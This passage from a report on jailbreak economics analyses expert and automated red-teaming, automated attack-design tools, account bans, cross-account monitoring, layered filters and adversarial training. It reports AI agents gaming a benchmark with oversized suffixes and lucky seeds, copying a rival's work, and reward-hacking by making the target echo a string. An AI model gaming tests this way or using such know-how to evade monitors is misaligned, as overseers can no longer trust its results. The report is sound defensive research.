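The expert's advantage was larger per candidate than in total, because the expert's pool was half the size of the random one. A candidate the expert chose was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. Expert-built jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more areas.

An expert saves an attacker a modest amount of money on Grok and Gemini. Random search on models this weak is cheap enough that expertise is helpful but not necessary. It cost at most nine cents per attempt on Grok and 13 cents on Gemini. With the expert's success rates, an attacker would need to try one or two candidates on Grok and about two on Gemini. Screening those candidates in all five areas and fully testing the first that passed would take between 150 and 200 attempts, or about $14 on Grok and $24 on Gemini. The expert therefore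 saves about $44 on Grok and $254 on Gemini, minus the value of the expert's time.

Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five areas, the two approaches' average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the areas weakest against one were nearly always weakest against the other. This is good evidence about the areas, but the study's design made a new kind of weakness hard to find. The expert had to use the same 67 parts as the program, in combinations fixed beforehand, and had to give every presentation an equal share of the pool. Without these restrictions, an expert would drop what failed and invent something else.

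A program could probably learn much of the expert's judgment from the random results. Because the random pool varied the parts independently, Timm and colleagues could measure how much each one raised or lowered the success rate. The five parts the expert favored most, relative to random search, all raised it. Five others that the expert left out had no effect or lowered it. A second search restricted to the helpful parts should come closer to the expert's results without an expert.

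Random search is a less convincing replacement for the people who invented and adapted the parts, because the program only searched combinations of their ideas. Its 6.3% success rate on Grok depends on how good those ideas were.

### People against programs

The strongest evidence for the value of human attackers comes from tests in which they can adapt. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that people succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests against defenses that held automated attacks to single-digit success rates. But the people had several turns, while the automated attacks got a single message. Some of the gap may be due to that difference, and attacker models can now hold multi-turn conversations too.

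Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defenses, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the best earlier prompts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants and a first prize of $8,000.

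People and the evolutionary search attacked 29 of the same scenarios, all of them prompt injections against AI agents. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search, with up to 800 attempts on each, succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The 100% figure overstates the human advantage, because it compares the combined results of up to several hundred participants per scenario with one run of one program. If each new run of the search had an independent 69% chance in every scenario, three runs would succeed in 97% of them. Scenarios differ in difficulty, so the real gain would be smaller, but Nasr and colleagues also expect more runs to help considerably, since results varied widely between runs. Comparing the program with individuals is fairer and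 shows a much smaller gap, though the comparison includes only three people, who did not put the same effort into every scenario.

In the competition, at most 2.4% of submissions against GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini worked in any challenge, with or without a defense, and many submissions came from beginners or from people sending the same thing repeatedly. The best participants stood out by needing fewer attempts, as few as 50.

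The automated attacks also depended on people. Nasr and colleagues chose the method that seemed most likely to beat each defense, edited the attacker model's instructions, and checked every success by hand. The checks mattered because, against one defense, the reinforcement-learning attack had learned to raise its score by repeating a string until the target echoed it, so that score did not measure how well the defense worked.

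Knowledge of the defense also helped. One of the 12 defenses, MELON, runs an agent a second time on a dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. The search got past MELON 76% of the time without details of how it worked, and 95% of the time with them. The researchers had to supply those details in that experiment, but they came from a published paper, which a language model can also read.

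Another way to price a jailbreak is by the expert time needed to find it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at AISI, Davies reports that the institute found jailbreaks for every leading system it examined. The time needed on some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is an increase from about $17 to $700. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. These are not the models that FAR.AI tested, so the $700 is not directly comparable with the $14,200. Still, people have found jailbreaks in hours on systems whose developers had worked hard to prevent them.

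Developers also rely on human attackers when they build safeguards. Anthropic, for example, red-teamed its Constitutional Classifiers for thousands of hours. It deployed these filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Human work remains a source of attacks on the newest models. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which takes its attacks from 19 public red-teaming competitions. In the November 2026 results on chemical weapons, a single attempt broke the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. These rates are averages over many attacks, so the best attacks presumably succeed more often.

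### Programs that design attacks

In every method described so far, people design the automated search for a prompt. Three projects from 2026 automate part of that design work.

*Claudini* gave AI coding agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms related to GCG, along with their scores. An agent studies earlier results, writes a new algorithm, runs it within a fixed computing budget and uses the score to plan the next one. The resulting algorithms broke OpenAI's content-screening model more often than earlier ones did. For that model, the computing budget for 100 rounds of this search was a third of the budget for one final attack, but that comparison leaves out running the agent itself.

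The agents can produce algorithms that also work on tasks they weren't developed for. In another run, the agents developed algorithms for making small models output random strings. The best of these succeeded in all 50 tests against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier algorithm succeeded 82% of the time, even after a standard program had tuned its settings.

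Most of the progress came from combining pieces of published algorithms and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search moving again. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the loss to 0.12 with the full library of published algorithms, but only to 2.12 when it started with just GCG and an internet connection. *Claudini* therefore removes much of the engineer's work of combining and tuning algorithms, but it still uses years of published human research.

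Automated search also needs some supervision. After about 95 rounds in one run, the agent ran out of legitimate improvements and began to game the test, for example by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and searching for random seeds that happened to score well. Its practice score improved, but its results on new requests didn't. The researchers had to stop and rewind another run after one agent started copying from a rival on the same computers. Like GCG, the algorithms need white-box access.

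*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) automated the design of attacks that need only the target's replies and a judge. GPT-5 wrote several complete attack programs in each generation. The system tested them on a small set of requests and added the best one to an archive that GPT-5 read before writing the next generation. Within six generations, the system produced a program that succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests to Llama 2 7B, a model on which PAIR and TAP had almost completely failed. The best hand-designed method in the comparison reached 60%.

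Programs designed against small open models also worked on closed ones without adjustment. They succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-5.1, 88% to GPT-5.2 and 48% to Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates come from an automatic judge. Five people reviewed a sample of 200 responses and rejected about 9% of those the judge had passed.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the system discovered strategies rather than recombining what it was given. It did do more than recombine the archive, but the strategies they describe were already in the research literature, which GPT-5 had learned from in training. The designs also kept reusing the same few ideas. In one series of ten generations, every generation used prompt templates and made new prompts by mixing and mutating old ones.

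When the researchers removed the stronger of the two hand-built methods from the starting archive, progress stopped after the second generation. Replacing GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 as the designer also gave weaker results. *AgenticRed* doesn't need a person to lay out the steps of an attack, but it does depend on a good human starting point and a very capable model.

Cost also limits this kind of search. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a prompt-injection agent that its developers designed by hand. They considered an automated search over designs but judged it prohibitively expensive, because testing each design takes so many calls to the target. Yuan and colleagues avoided most of this expense by evolving their programs against small models on their own hardware, which helps only if the designs transfer to other models.

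The third project, *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), automates the more routine job of turning a paper about a jailbreak into a program anyone can run. One language model reads the paper and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. The system reproduced 30 published attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. It could consult the original code for 22 of them and had only the paper for the other eight.

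The reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Individual errors ranged from 16 points too low to 20 too high, with a typical error of 5.7 points. The average is probably slightly inflated, because the system retried only when a result fell more than ten points short, and kept the new version only if it scored at least as well. The reproductions are still accurate enough for most purposes.

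*Jailbreak Foundry* replaces the engineer who would otherwise reimplement each published attack, but researchers still invent the attacks. Fang and colleagues built it so that developers could test models against new attacks without waiting the usual weeks or months after publication. Attackers could use the same process to run newly published jailbreaks sooner.

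## When attempts are watched, limited or fail

So far, this report has assumed that a failed attempt costs the attacker a little money and leaves them free to try again. That is always true when the model runs on the attacker's own computer. But a company that hosts a model can slow a search down, detect it and close the attacker's account.

Take a request with a p of 1 in 10,000, at an assumed $0.001 per attempt. A success costs $10 in queries on average. If the provider closes accounts after 50 attempts on average and each replacement costs $5, the search also uses about 200 accounts, or $1,000. In general the expected cost is

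$$\frac{1}{p}\left(c+\frac{a}{k}\right)$$

where c is the price of an attempt, a is the price of an account and k is the average number of attempts before closure. In the example, accounts add ten cents to every attempt, a hundred times the price of the query. But the bill is still proportional to 1/p, so an attacker who can always get another account only faces a higher price.

The outcome is different if the attacker can't keep replacing accounts. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance s of ending the search for good. The chance that a success comes first is about

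$$\frac{p}{p+s}$$

For someone with only one account, s is 1 in 50. For someone with a large supply, s might be 1 in 5,000, if one closure in 100 leads the provider to the whole operation. The table shows the chance of ever succeeding, however much the attacker is willing to spend:

| p | One account | Large supply of accounts | Attacker's own copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 98% | 100% |
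| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 33% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 100% |

When s is far larger than p, making success ten times rarer cuts the chance of ever succeeding about tenfold. Extra money doesn't help, because the search ends before the attacker can spend it. When working prompts are rare, the attacker has to fail many times first, and each failure gives the provider a chance to notice.

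### Models that anyone can download

No provider sees the attempts on a downloaded model, so s is zero and only hardware limits the speed of the search. The attacker may not need to search. Panfilov and colleagues trained the refusals out of their attacker models. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write harmful requests for their test, along with sample answers for grading. They also chose open models to rate the requests, because closed ones often refused.

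The provider of a hosted model can add defenses outside the model, such as filters, but someone who downloads a model can leave them out. An attacker using a downloadable model therefore has to pay at most the compute bill for finding a rare prompt, and safeguards on a hosted model protect only the abilities that downloadable models lack.

### Limits and account closures

As He and colleagues note, commercial providers impose quotas and rate limits, and repeated adversarial queries can lead to warnings, restrictions or suspension. A rate limit slows a search without stopping it, and the delay is longer for rarer successes. At 1,000 attempts a day, a success with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per attempt takes ten days on average, while one with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 takes nearly three years, by which time the provider may have replaced the model.

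Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so we can't tell from them how often or how soon a jailbreak search ends in a ban. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans. The low rate of appeals could mean that most bans were correct, or that many people found it easier to open another account.

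The best evidence on replacement accounts comes from a different kind of abuse, in which companies train their own models on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies doing this with Claude. The companies made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced banned accounts with new ones. At 670 attempts per account, the search in the example would need only 15 accounts, costing $75.

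A jailbreak search would probably lose accounts faster than that. Each prompt in these campaigns could look harmless by itself, whereas a search for a rare jailbreak produces a long series of harmful requests that the model refuses. Still, the campaigns show that a well-funded organization can treat replacing closed accounts as an operating expense. Most individuals can't, so the same enforcement may stop them but only add to an organization's expenses.

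Identity checks raise the price of an account. Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic now sometimes asks for a government ID and a live selfie when activity looks fraudulent or abusive. If such checks raised the price of a replacement account from $5 to $50, the example search would cost about $10,000.

Enforcement also varies between companies. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that the security company ThreatDown found a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. Customers don't have to search for jailbreaks themselves, and the seller can spread the cost of finding one and keeping accounts open across all customers.

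### Watching many attempts together

In UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), automated search defeated deployed classifiers for a few hundred dollars, but it needed hundreds of thousands of queries on accounts exempt from bans. At 50 attempts per account, this would use up thousands of ordinary accounts. The institute therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, since a filter that examines one interaction at a time cannot detect a long search.

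A weak signal becomes much stronger when a monitor counts it over many messages. Suppose a filter flags 20% of a searcher's attempts and 1% of ordinary messages. Acting on every flag would interrupt one ordinary message in 100 and still miss four attempts in five. A monitor that acts only after five flags in 50 messages would catch 98% of searchers and about one ordinary user in 7,000.

Even that would mean roughly 15,000 mistakes for every 100 million users. The real number would be higher, because flags on ordinary users aren't independent. A security researcher or a toxicologist may trigger the filter every day for good reasons. A provider would need to have a person review such accounts, or run a second check, before closing them.

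Counting flags on each account also misses a campaign spread over many accounts. Anthropic caught the distillation campaigns partly by comparing accounts. For example, a harmless-looking prompt may arrive in tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Comparing accounts requires stored records. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of customer data to investigate jailbreaks, and said the policy had real drawbacks with customers.

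Monitoring is least useful when the attacker does most of the searching elsewhere, as with GCG and Jailbreak-Zero. *GPT-Red* describes a similar test in which OpenAI used its trained attacker, GPT-Red, against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red developed its attack on a close simulation, then used it on the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and canceling another customer's order.

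That attack was a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak, and OpenAI supplied an unusually good copy to practice on. People attacking a leading chatbot rarely have such a good substitute, and watching attempts is most useful when they lack one.

### How layers of filters lower p

A hosted model can have one filter on the user's message and another on the reply. Suppose that a candidate prompt has a 5% chance of passing the input filter, that the model complies with 10% of the prompts that pass, and that the output filter misses 5% of the harmful replies. Then

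$$p = 0.05\times 0.10\times 0.05 = 0.00025$$

or 1 in 4,000. Without the filters it would be 1 in 10. The average bill for queries rises from one cent to $4, which is still trivial, but the search now uses about 80 accounts instead of finishing on the first. A filter therefore helps twice, because it makes success rarer and gives the provider a record of the failures.

The multiplication assumes the layers make different mistakes. If every harmful reply that gets past the input filter also fools the output filter, the second filter adds nothing and p is 1 in 200. Providers also lose some of the benefit if their error messages reveal which layer refused, because the searcher can use this to guide the next attempt.

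Timm and colleagues recommend layering safeguards that check different things. A text filter can miss a harmful answer written in code or in another language. A monitor that reads the model's private reasoning may catch the same answer before the model disguises it, and a monitor that reads the model's internal activations doesn't depend on the wording. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on such combinations.

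Stricter filters lower p for attackers, but they also block more legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. This creates a safety margin, so that a prompt that gets slightly past the filter reaches only low-risk material. The margin for Fable 5 was the largest Anthropic had used, and many users complained. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The original filter must have been diverting a great many harmless questions, including some from nurses and students.

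### What a patch changes

Patching shortens the time a working prompt stays useful. If each jailbreak costs F dollars and the provider blocks it after L days, an attacker who needs continuous access spends F/L dollars a day. FAR.AI estimated an average cost of $58 for Grok 4.5, so weekly patches would cost the attacker about $8 a day. For models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, its minimum estimate was $14,200, which would come to about $2,000 a day. Fast patching is therefore a strong defense only when jailbreaks are expensive to find. It does little against someone who needs a single answer today, or against a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret.

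Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. On June 12 the US government restricted foreign access to the model, and Anthropic, which couldn't check users' nationality, suspended access for everyone. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1.

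The incident was less serious than the response to it suggests. Anthropic found that several other models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the finding. The patch also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

A 99% block rate would be weak protection if the remaining 1% of replies were useful and the attacker could retry freely, because 100 attempts cost ten cents in the running example. Anthropic says the few replies that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% also applies only to the reported technique. Shen and colleagues showed in 2023 that slightly rewording a prompt can undo much of a patch.

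FAR.AI's results suggest that one narrow patch achieves little on a weak model. Of its 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. If SpaceXAI blocked one of them, the average number of candidates an attacker must try would rise from 15.9 to 16.1. To make the search ten times as long, SpaceXAI would have to block about 57 of the 63, which a patch can do only if it targets something that many of them share.

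Some updates do have broad effects. The expert's pool contained ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number stayed about the same or rose. SpaceXAI is unlikely to have blocked ten of FAR.AI's combinations one by one, so it apparently improved its biology safeguards as a whole. The improvement didn't carry over to chemistry or explosives.

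Anthropic doesn't expect patches to stop every jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that perfect resistance is probably impossible for now and that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. The company aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect and stop the ones that succeed.

Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks fits this aim with one exception. A jailbreak gets a lower severity score if turning it into an attack takes a lot of human effort, and the scale counts "many retries" as effort. But a program can do the retrying, so retries should lower the score only where the provider limits or watches them.

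### Running the search for the defense

Developers can search for working prompts before anyone else has access to the model, and without risking account bans. If they train the model on what they find, they can lower p for a whole class of prompts instead of blocking one wording. *GPT-Red* argues that this requires a constant supply of new attacks, because a model trained on a fixed collection learns to recognize those attacks but stays vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

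OpenAI generates the supply by training an attacker and several defenders against each other. A typical round goes like this:

1. The program gives a defender a task, such as searching a set of files, and chooses something the attacker may alter, such as one search result.
2. The attacker gets a malicious goal, tests drafts on the defender and submits one final attack.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider could not carry out, and the attacker earns nothing for them.
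4. The defender does its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting it and completing the original task. Both models then learn from the result.

The defender must complete its task because a model that refused everything would be very hard to attack but useless. OpenAI reports that the training left GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities intact. The training used about as much computation as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs, far more than most attackers could afford.

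In a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of that lead comes from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5, which did not have GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could query the target first.

The defenders also improved. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but after further training the rate on GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10%. Only 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack is in the user's own message, succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol.

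A rate of 0.05% is one success in 2,000 attempts. If it applied evenly, an attacker as good as GPT-Red would spend about $2 on queries at the example price, so the improvement would hardly matter on a model that nobody watched. If accounts closed after 50 attempts, the same attacker would need about 40 accounts, and an attacker with only one would have a 2.4% chance of success. Most of the protection would come from combining a lower p with watching attempts.

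The 0.05% figure also comes from the attacker that GPT-5.6 trained against, so the test favors the model. Most of the published results concern prompt injection, although the project also covers jailbreaks. OpenAI says that as it scaled up training, it kept finding new threats that broke existing models, and that more training reduced those threats too.

That pattern supports the usual objection to patching, that fixing known prompts leaves others to be found. Davies, whose team at the UK institute has attacked leading models for two years, says that every advance by defenders has led attackers to build something more sophisticated, and that developers are a long way from solving the problem. Nothing in the record contradicts this. But the objection doesn't account for how hard the next prompt is to find. A narrow patch on a weak model adds little difficulty, while broad training and layered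 filters have made new prompts harder to find on the best-defended models. GPT-5.6 Sol's success in FAR.AI's test is useful evidence because OpenAI didn't design the test. A harder test would replace FAR.AI's fixed attacks with an attacker that was as well trained as GPT-Red but that GPT-5.6 had never trained against.
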